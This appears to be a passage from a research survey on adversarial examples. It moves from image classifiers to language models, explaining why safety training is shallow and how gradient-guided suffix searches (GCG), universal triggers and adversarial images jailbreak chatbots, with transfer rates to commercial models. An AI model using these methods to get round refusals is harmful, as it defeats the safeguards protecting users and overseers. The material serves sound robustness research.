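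In his main experiment, Nakkiran changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, kept giving the right answer. The attack still worked 98.6 per cent of the time. But a new network trained on the altered images with their wrong labels scored 2.5 per cent on the real test, compared with 23.7 per cent when the images came from the ordinary attack. Some adversarial examples are therefore just bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network that teach another network nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and had never claimed that features were the only cause.

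Crawford and colleagues measured what share of successful attacks were bugs by comparing each attacked network with four copies trained from different random starting points. They counted an altered image as a bug if it barely affected the copies. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up 64 per cent of successful attacks when each pixel could change by 1/255, 40 per cent at 3/255, and 0.2 per cent at 8/255, a common size in robustness tests. So the feature account covers nearly all attacks at 8/255, provided the copies learn the same features.

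The evidence for the account's second prediction is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network kept 42.2 per cent accuracy under perturbations of size 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent. The network trained on robust features had apparently built fragile features from them, so fragility can't be a property of the data alone.

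These features may also be less alien than they seem. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people did well above chance when asked to guess which label a machine had given an adversarial image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the features are of little use to networks trained without labels, which suggests they are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

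### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Several theorems bypass the network altogether. They rest on concentration of measure: in many dimensions, almost every point on a sphere lies a short step from any region that covers half of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to a classifier that assigns some class to at most half of the sphere. Everything outside that class then covers at least half, and so comes close to nearly every point inside. For a random example of the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be fooled by a change of at most ε is at least

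1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here n is the number of dimensions, the sphere has radius 1, and V is the class's density at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. A class spread evenly over half the sphere has a V of 2. For such a class, with ε at 0.1, the formula guarantees that at least 24 per cent of examples in 100 dimensions, and 99.2 per cent in 1,000, are either misclassified already or can be misclassified after a change no larger than ε. The formula doesn't include the classifier's design, so a better architecture would not help.

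The weak point is V, because real classes are packed far more tightly. Shafahi and colleagues give a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1:

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the peak density and ε the straight-line length of the change. Suppose a class of small colour images, with 3,072 values each, filled a box covering half the range of every value. Any real class is far more concentrated than this, since most points in the box look like noise. Even for this box, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of only 1.7.

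Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause. Their theorems apply to every classifier, including a person sorting photographs, yet people are not fooled by these changes. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the space, a condition that natural images probably meet. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably treats Shafahi and colleagues' results as a warning about geometry that doesn't rule out robustness on real images.

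A more recent account is based on the geometry of the model instead of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90 per cent confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was confident, and repeated this many times to measure how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. If the set for a class extends in nearly every direction, any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, though the best still had about 250 dimensions.

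The correlation between the dimension count and fragility comes partly from the method. A fragile network needs only a slight change to its input to become confident, so the samples remain almost identical to the noise they started from, and that noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions by construction. The count may therefore be as much a measure of fragility as an explanation for it.

### Features that share directions

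Researchers who study the inside of networks have proposed another cause, called superposition. A layer that outputs d numbers has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. If few of them are active at once, it can pack them in at slight angles to one another. Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, taken to have length 1, and aᵢ for how active it is. A later layer that reads feature j from the layer's output h then gets

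vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because most of the aᵢ are zero, but an attacker can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes feature j the way the attacker wants. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about pixels. Applied to features, it gives a reason why the weak directions exist.

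In small artificial networks, there is strong evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a network that picks the class with the most evidence in its input. They found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network's middle layer had one dimension per class. With a narrower layer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that more superposition made a similar network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

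Real networks are harder to test because nobody can change their superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis could only compare image networks of different robustness and estimate the superposition in each. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break a layer's activity into separate features, and found that it reconstructed the robust networks' activity more accurately. This evidence is indirect because, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the network uses the features found.

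Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition is the primary cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, and their results support the weaker claim. When they forced ten-class image classifiers through a final layer of two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack very well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. Both figures are averages over successful attacks, so attacks still worked when the overlap in that layer explained little about them. Those attacks may be due to superposition in earlier layers or to something else.

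The superposition and feature accounts differ on where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how it appears in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to which other features share its direction in a network. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

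None of these explanations depends on convolution, so if any of them is right, replacing convolution should not remove the problem. Researchers could test this with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them the way a language model processes tokens.

Early results suggested that vision transformers were more robust to attack than convolutional networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) attributed the advantage it found to features that contain less high-frequency information (fine variation from pixel to pixel). But Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such studies compared models of different sizes trained in different ways. They matched a small transformer with a convolutional network of similar capacity and trained both with the transformer's recipe, including its heavy augmentation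 (random alterations to the training images). The convolutional network became just as robust to attack. The transformer kept an advantage only on unfamiliar kinds of images, and they attribute that advantage to its architecture.

But *RobustART* (2021), a large benchmark that also standardized training across models, found nearly the reverse, with transformers more robust to adversarial noise and less robust to natural noise. It also found that augmentation usually lowers adversarial robustness while improving resistance to natural noise, so training models the same way doesn't necessarily make the comparison neutral.

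Comparisons between architectures also depend on the attack. The ordinary convolutional network that Crawford and colleagues attacked kept 66.5 per cent accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255, 3.7 per cent at 3/255 and 0.7 per cent at 8/255. Undefended architectures can differ visibly only in the narrow range where attacks are weak enough to leave some accuracy to compare. An attack that suits one architecture badly will also make that architecture look more robust than it is, as happened with neural networks in 2013.

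Comparing adversarially trained models avoids the first of these problems. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found no advantage for transformers on CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet dataset, a transformer reached 38.61 per cent robust accuracy, against a previous best of 38.14. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) claims larger gains from the architecture, but only with weaker data augmentation than transformers normally receive. Architecture probably makes some difference, but the first paper's transformer still failed on about three-fifths of attacked ImageNet images, so it remains vulnerable, as earlier models were.

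### Why safety training fails

Language models inherit all of these weaknesses and have others, because they must also decide whether to answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. In some contexts, the training to be helpful outweighs the training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much smaller range of text than the main training, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

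The two causes need different remedies, because broader safety data should narrow the mismatch but won't remove a conflict between objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for the mismatch. In its experiments, safeguards that worked on familiar cases failed on inputs further from the safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both causes as hypotheses and says researchers don't yet understand well why particular safeguards fail.

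Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe a more specific weakness, which one can measure. At each position in an answer, compare the probabilities P that the safety-trained model gives to the possible next tokens w with the probabilities Q from the same model before safety training:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w)·log(P(w)/Q(w))

The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero where the two models agree. In the models that Qi and colleagues studied, it was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. Since a language model predicts each token from those before it, a refusal at the start usually leads to a harmless answer. If the answer starts differently, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. Qi and colleagues also made simple refusal openings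 more likely in models without safety training. This alone made those models about as safe as the safety-trained ones in standard tests.

Later work suggests that the shallowness is more in the model's behaviour than in what it can recognise. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn at various points in a harmful answer, then examined the model's internal activity at those tokens. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly that activity distinguished harmful from harmless text, but the model didn't use this information to stop. Activity at the answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

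The transformer architecture does not require shallow training either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request and record a decision before answering. The divergence then spread over the whole assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded in the answer.

### Telling the causes apart

Linearity, fragile features, geometry and superposition can affect any trained network. Language models have the conditions for superposition. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers. Competing objectives (in the sense of Wei and colleagues) and shallow refusals come from safety training, and a model without it has no refusals to break. Safety training also creates mismatched generalisation, because it covers a narrower range of inputs than the training before it. This is a form of a familiar problem, the failure of the stationarity assumption.

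An experiment could separate the general causes from the specific ones. Researchers would make four versions of one language model, two with ordinary safety training and two with improved safety training that uses more varied examples and acts on the whole answer. One version in each pair would also get adversarial training on an unrelated task, such as judging whether film reviews are favourable. The researchers would then develop new attacks against each version, with equal effort, and measure how often they could break its refusals, change its verdicts on reviews, and cause errors on a third task that neither the improved safety training nor the adversarial training had covered.

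If safety training is the main problem, improving it should protect refusals while the reviews stay easy to flip. If the general causes matter more, refusals should stay fragile until the model as a whole becomes more robust. The third task tests whether the whole model has become more robust, since adversarial training on reviews might protect only reviews. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* already provides part of the material. It compares matched language models with and without adversarial training, but it examines their internal features and circuits, not their refusals.

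## Attacks on text, and attacks that transfer between models

The gradient attacks on image classifiers make many tiny changes at once. A pixel is a number, so an attacker can raise it from 0.500 to 0.507 and still have a valid image that looks the same. A token can't be changed by a small amount in this way, because its number in the vocabulary is only a label, and token 501 may have nothing to do with token 500.

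A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. An attacker can compute this gradient but can't follow it in small steps, because a small step away from one token's embedding leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Rounding that point to the nearest token usually restores the original token.

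Text also has no good equivalent of the perturbation bound. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if every pixel changes by at most 8/255. But replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review is about the smallest possible word-level edit, and a sound classifier should change its answer.

### Ranking replacements with a gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose between whole replacements. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for every symbol in the alphabet, holding a 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss J then has an entry for every symbol at every position, including all the symbols that aren't there. Swapping symbol a for symbol b turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

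∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

An attacker can rank every possible swap by running the network once and computing one gradient. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the network separately for each symbol at each position. The formula uses the same linear approximation as the fast gradient sign method, but each step replaces a whole symbol, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The search therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps several promising versions of the text.

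Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. Changing at most a tenth of a story's characters was enough to make the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90 per cent confidence on more than 90 per cent of the stories. Changing one letter of "mood" moved a story about the Soweto township from world news to science and technology. Human readers barely noticed such edits, and their median accuracy fell from 87.5 to 85.7 per cent.

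Words were much harder to attack than characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. Under those rules, swapping one or two words fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. The attack on characters had relied on misspellings that a reader can still understand, much as spammers did when they replaced letters with digits.

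### Triggers that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement that the text look unchanged. They searched for triggers, short sequences of tokens that produce a chosen output when added to any input from a data set. The idea came from research on images, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) had described universal perturbations, single patterns that make a classifier fail on most of the photographs they are added to.

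A trigger has to work on inputs that the attacker hasn't seen, so the search minimises the average loss for the chosen output over many inputs. To compare replacements for one token of the trigger, it uses the token embeddings:

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e)·∇L

e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of a candidate token, and ∇L is the gradient of the average loss with respect to e. Suppose a model's embeddings have only two numbers, e is (0.2, 0.5), and ∇L is (−3, 1).

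| Candidate | Embedding e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.7, −0.1) | −2.2 |
| B | (0.1, −0.6) | (−0.1, −1.1) | −0.8 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.1) | +1.9 |

Candidate A has the best gradient estimate, but the gradient describes the loss only near the current token. A is some distance from that token, so the true loss with A could be higher than with B. The search therefore puts the most promising candidates into the text, runs the model, and keeps those that lower the loss.

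A trigger of three words cut one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. In another task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding one well-chosen word to it reduced accuracy from about 90 per cent to below 2 per cent. The most effective words were ordinary, several of them negatives, and Wallace and colleagues found that they matched known biases in the data set. Such a word is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful but non-robust feature, though people can easily see it, unlike the pixel patterns.

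### A weak attack and a stronger one

By 2023 the main targets for attack were chatbots with safety training. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing search methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to decline harmful requests. The better method got Vicuna to produce toxic text in at most 8 per cent of cases.

To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that were certain to have a solution. They put a huge number of different openings before a piece of text, ran GPT-2, a small older model, on each combination, and looked for a next token that turned up only about once in a million. They then tested whether each attack could find any opening that produced that token. The better attack solved 11.1 per cent of the problems, and only 30.6 per cent when it could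 use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness, as the stalled gradient attacks of 2013 had been for neural networks. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed against safety-trained chatbots.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the conjecture within weeks. Its method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for text that makes a model more likely to begin its response by complying when a user adds the text to a harmful request. The method targets the opening because a model that has begun to comply usually continues, a weakness that researchers later traced to shallow safety training. Zou and colleagues say that very similar versions of each element already existed, and they credit the method's success to combining them carefully.

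In tests on 100 harmful requests not used in the search, one text found this way succeeded on 98 per cent with Vicuna and 84 per cent with the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When Zou and colleagues gave the strongest earlier method the same objective, it also reached 98 per cent on Vicuna, but only 35 per cent on Llama 2. So the improvement over Carlini and colleagues' results came partly from a better search and partly from an easier objective, since the model only had to begin complying with a request the user had already made.

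The resulting text is usually gibberish, but this doesn't matter in a jailbreak because the user is the attacker and has nobody to deceive. The threat model therefore no longer requires hiding the change, which had been central to adversarial images.

### Images bring back the continuous input

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes sound, along with text. In the common design, a network called an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small connecting network converts these into the same form as token embeddings. The language model then receives vectors that need not match any token's embedding. Every step from pixels to output is differentiable, so an attacker with the model's parameters can compute the gradient with respect to each pixel and use it to adjust the image in small steps.

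The encoders also bring their own weaknesses, because developers usually pretrain them as ordinary vision models. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) make this point in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. Of the 65 studies whose experiments they tabulate, 58 involve images or video.

Carlini and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the images given to three kinds of open multimodal model. The attack succeeded every time, although the paper's text attacks had mostly failed against similar language models.

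Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a single image could do more general damage. They altered a photograph of a panda to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely as output, then gave it to the model MiniGPT-4 with harmful requests on other subjects. For comparison, they also searched for attack text that took up as many tokens as the image. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

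| Input added to the request | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Image altered by at most 16/255 per pixel | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% |
| Image with no limit on changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% |
| Searched text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% |

MiniGPT-4 answered half of the requests about violence before any attack, so its safety training was already weak. Even so, the image led it to produce harmful output well beyond the subject of the sentences used to make the image. The text attack did this less reliably and took about 12 times as much computation.

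Part of the reason is that an image gives the attacker more options than text does. In MiniGPT-4, an image takes up the space of 32 tokens. Qi and colleagues calculate that there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of that size, but at most 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. They added that better search methods might narrow the gap between image and text attacks, and Zou and colleagues soon showed that the methods could be improved considerably.

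These experiments required access to the parameters of the model under attack. Companies keep the parameters of most leading models private, so the 2023 results on small open models are little evidence about closed models unless the same images also work on them.

### Transfer between classifiers

An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works against a different one. Szegedy's group saw this in 2013, when images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with different layers, and even networks trained on a separate set of digits. Biggio's group depended on transfer the same year when it used surrogate models to attack PDF detectors.

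Papernot and colleagues used this approach against commercial image classifiers in 2016. They could only send images and read the returned labels, so they trained a surrogate on those labels (itself a rough way of copying a model) and prepared their attacks on the surrogate. Universal perturbations made attacks easier still because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, they often work on several models as well as on many inputs. Someone can compute one and give it to people who have no access to any model.

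*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) briefly reviews several explanations for why attacks transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) found conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between simple models. Demontis and colleagues (2019) stressed the complexity of the models and how closely their gradients agree. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models trained on similar data learn the same useful non-robust features, so a change that exploits such a feature to mislead one model misleads the others too.

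The shared-feature account fits the results of Crawford and colleagues, who found that nearly all the larger attacks on a network also affected retrained copies of it. However, the copies had the same architecture and training data as the original, and the account predicts that attacks will transfer less well between networks that differ more in these respects.

In 2019, triggers transferred well between models on one task and less well on another. For the task with two sentences, Wallace and colleagues used two models to find trigger words, then tested those words on a third model with a different kind of embedding. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, the third model lost 90 points of accuracy, slightly more than either model attacked directly. All three had learned the same bias from the same data. In question answering, a trigger made one model give a planted answer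 to 48.3 per cent of questions beginning with "who", but it worked on only 4.2 to 21.9 per cent of them with three other models.

### Do text attacks transfer to closed chatbots?

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that attack text found using two families of open chatbot, Vicuna and Guanaco, also worked on commercial models. They added the text to 388 harmful requests sent to those models. The table gives the share of requests with which the models complied.

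| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One text, found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One text, found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, an attack succeeds if at least one of the four texts works. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker can do but overstates how well any single text transfers. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of eight answers complied.

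The attack worked well on OpenAI's models but hardly affected Claude 2, as the shared-feature account would lead one to expect. Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which Zou and colleagues suggest as a reason for the attack's success on OpenAI's models.

They also found that transfer improved early in the search and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. The later steps were probably fitting quirks of the surrogates. This qualifies the advice from Biggio's group that an attacker should push the surrogate to a confident mistake, because beyond some point more optimisation makes the attack less effective on other models.

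Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the resulting text on 13 open models. They subtracted the harmful answers that each model gave without the added text, and judged the answers with a separate classifier, whereas earlier work had looked for set phrases. Transfer was inconsistent. For three models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average increase in harmful answers was zero. Text found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

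The resistant models were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, while most of the vulnerable ones were trained only to imitate example answers. This difference can't fully explain the resistance, because Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which was also trained on comparisons. They saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Part of Meade and colleagues' evidence is hard to interpret. When they ran the search directly on the larger Llama 2, harmful answers rose by an average of only 4 percentage points. An attack that hardly works on its own surrogate can't reveal much about transfer, and Zou and colleagues had done far better on the smaller Llama 2. Meade and colleagues argue that most runs of the search don't find a transferable text, and that a paper should report how many runs it took. They don't claim that no such texts exist for these models. They also say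 their results don't contradict those of 2023, which seems right, since the earlier paper showed that some texts transfer to some models and theirs shows that the effect isn't dependable.

More recent work has tried to predict when transfer will happen. Ball and colleagues produced 10,000 attack texts for each of four open models and looked at what the texts did inside them. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal. To find it, one subtracts the average activity a on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

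v = mean(a on harmful requests) − mean(a on harmless requests)

The push of an attack text is then how far it moves a request back along that direction:

push = a(request)·v − a(request + text)·v

The texts that worked on other requests and other models had a strong push, and requests that started out less aligned with v were easier to unlock. Similarity in meaning between the requests explained at most 5 per cent of the variation. Ball and colleagues then used these findings to improve the attack, which suggests that the push helps cause the attack's success. Texts found on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than texts found on Qwen did on Llama.

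*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 20 open models of between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. It measures how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary requests, by checking whether both place the same requests close together, and how well a fixed set of jailbreaks transfers between them. No pair of very similar models had low transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. This extends the shared-feature account from pixel patterns to internal representations. Neither 2025 study tested closed models, and the models Ball and colleagues used were small or already old.

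### Image attacks that transfer, and image attacks that don't

Altered images transfer well between classifiers, so researchers expected image jailbreaks to transfer between multimodal models. Qi and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2023. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic output from 34.2 to 57.5 per cent on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2 to 17.9 per cent on LLaVA, which uses a different one. But their test counted toxic continuations of provocative text, which are easier to elicit than useful help with a harmful request.

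In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. The optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for, but almost never any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the target made no difference. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

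Attacks developed on one model transferred only to near-copies of it, and only partially. When two models began from identical components and one then trained on extra data, an attack on one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the attacked model. Attacks developed on eight near-copies together transferred strongly to a ninth model, unless the ninth had been trained through a different sequence of stages. An outsider attacking a closed model rarely has near-copies of it.

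Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on where the attack enters the model. Write a network as f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input, a list of H numbers, and w is the final set of weights. Now build a second network that computes exactly the same function but with its representation rotated by a matrix Q:

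φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

Any change to x affects both networks identically. But if the attacker adds a change δ to the representation itself, the first network's output shifts by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). With a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way, and the average size of its effect, relative to the effect on the first, is about

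√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096 this comes to 1.2 per cent. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input and still share almost no weaknesses in their representations.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a multimodal language model. An image acts more like a change to the model's internal activity, they say, because the encoder's output is placed directly among the embeddings. Their experiments support the general distinction. When they optimised embeddings directly, without requiring them to match any tokens, the results jailbroke the attacked language model but mostly failed on others of the same width. Text jailbreaks found on two multimodal models at a time transferred to others, with success rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

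The application to images is less certain. Two multimodal models given the same picture receive the same pixels, as two classifiers do, and the proof does not cover models that compute different functions. Whether an altered image transfers should depend on whether the models respond to it similarly, and for some purposes they clearly do.

One such purpose is to make a model describe the wrong picture. The attacker alters an ordinary image until several open encoders represent it much as they represent a chosen target image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches local details of the two images as well as their overall representation, and reports that this misled closed commercial models more reliably than earlier methods did. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive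 Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success in 69.2 per cent of attempts on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on its successor, Claude 4.7.

Universal perturbations have also carried over. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a method that produces one pattern for each target picture, which an attacker can add to images the pattern was not made for. The method succeeded in 61.7 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o, compared with 38.0 per cent for an older universal method. Even a conventional classifier can serve as the surrogate. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), the strongest attack prepared on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, caused GPT-4o to misidentify the subject of 75 per cent of images and Claude 3.5 to misidentify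 the subject of 82 per cent when the question was open-ended.

All these percentages depend on what counts as success, usually a minimum score for how closely the model's description matches the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests four older methods with a strict threshold of 0.9, and all four have a success rate of zero on all six closed models. The strict threshold only partly explains this, because the methods' average similarity to the target was never above 0.06, which means they had hardly changed the descriptions.

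The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attack transfers. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of shopping agents that read product images, reports that attacks built with one surrogate succeeded on GPT-4o 13 to 16 per cent of the time, while those built with two or more succeeded 41 to 45 per cent of the time. Its attack reached 82 per cent on the encoder CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and between 39 and 52 per cent on three other encoders. The paper calls these figures preliminary, but they fit the other evidence that an attack on what several encoders have in common transfers better than an attack on one.

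These attacks probably succeeded where those of Schaeffer and colleagues failed because the attackers had a different goal. Encoders learn to represent what a picture shows, often from similar data, so a change that makes one encoder represent a different object has a good chance of working on another. A jailbreak must also pass through the connecting network and overcome the safety training, both of which differ between models. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that image jailbreaks did transfer between models whose representations were closely alike after the connecting network. Testing both goals with the same surrogates and targets would show whether the goal explains the difference.

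Some attacks through images don't need a gradient on the target, and ready-made ones also transfer unevenly. *PHANTOM* (2026) runs a fixed collection of multimodal attacks on nine open and six closed models. One attack worked on nearly all the other models but largely failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Testing those two with only that attack would have made them look safe, but they were particularly vulnerable to another attack that was less effective on the open models.

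### What the move to text changed

Attacks on text still use the gradient to rank possible changes, but they can't take the small steps that image attacks take. With images, an attacker who follows the gradient improves the attack almost continuously, and Madry's group found that runs from different starting points end with similar losses. Token searches are less regular. The attacker has to check guesses by running the model, the search can miss solutions that are known to exist, and two runs with the same aim may produce one text that works and one that doesn't. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

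The perturbation bound also doesn't carry over to language models, at least for jailbreaks, so there is no longer a convenient curve of accuracy against ε. Attacks still transfer between models, but their success now depends heavily on the attacker's goal and how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Developers can't rely on private parameters to stop an attack prepared on another model, although an attack that works on an open model may fail on theirs.

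## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers apply the same principle to other defences. If a defence depends on a secret design, it stops working once an attacker steals, buys or works out that design.

For a learned system, the principle calls for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a realistic threat model lets the attacker send the model inputs and know at least its architecture and training algorithm. Randomness is the nearest thing to a key. In their tests, a defence may keep its random choices secret while it runs, but the attacker knows how it makes them.

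Running well-known attacks is not enough to test a new defence, even if they are the best available. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, researchers developed those attacks and chose their settings against older defences, so the attacks may work badly against a new one. An unsuitable attack had already given a misleading result for the PDF detector that missed only two extra files in 5,000.

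### How a masked gradient makes a weak model look strong

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, one of the first prominent defences for image networks. They reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from about 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The method trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. During training, it divides the network's class scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. It drops this division after training, which leaves the network with much larger scores than usual.

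Suppose a network chooses between two classes and scores the correct one higher by s. Its probability for the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the gradient of the loss with respect to s has size 1 − p. When s is 5, the gradient is about 0.007, which is small but usable. If training at temperature 100 has raised s to 500, the gradient is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point.

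Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which score is largest, so the images that fooled the network before still fool it. Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2016 with an attack that used the scores instead of the probabilities. It succeeded every time, with or without distillation. The flat outputs that stalled the attack on neural networks in 2013 had the same effect as distillation, but by accident.

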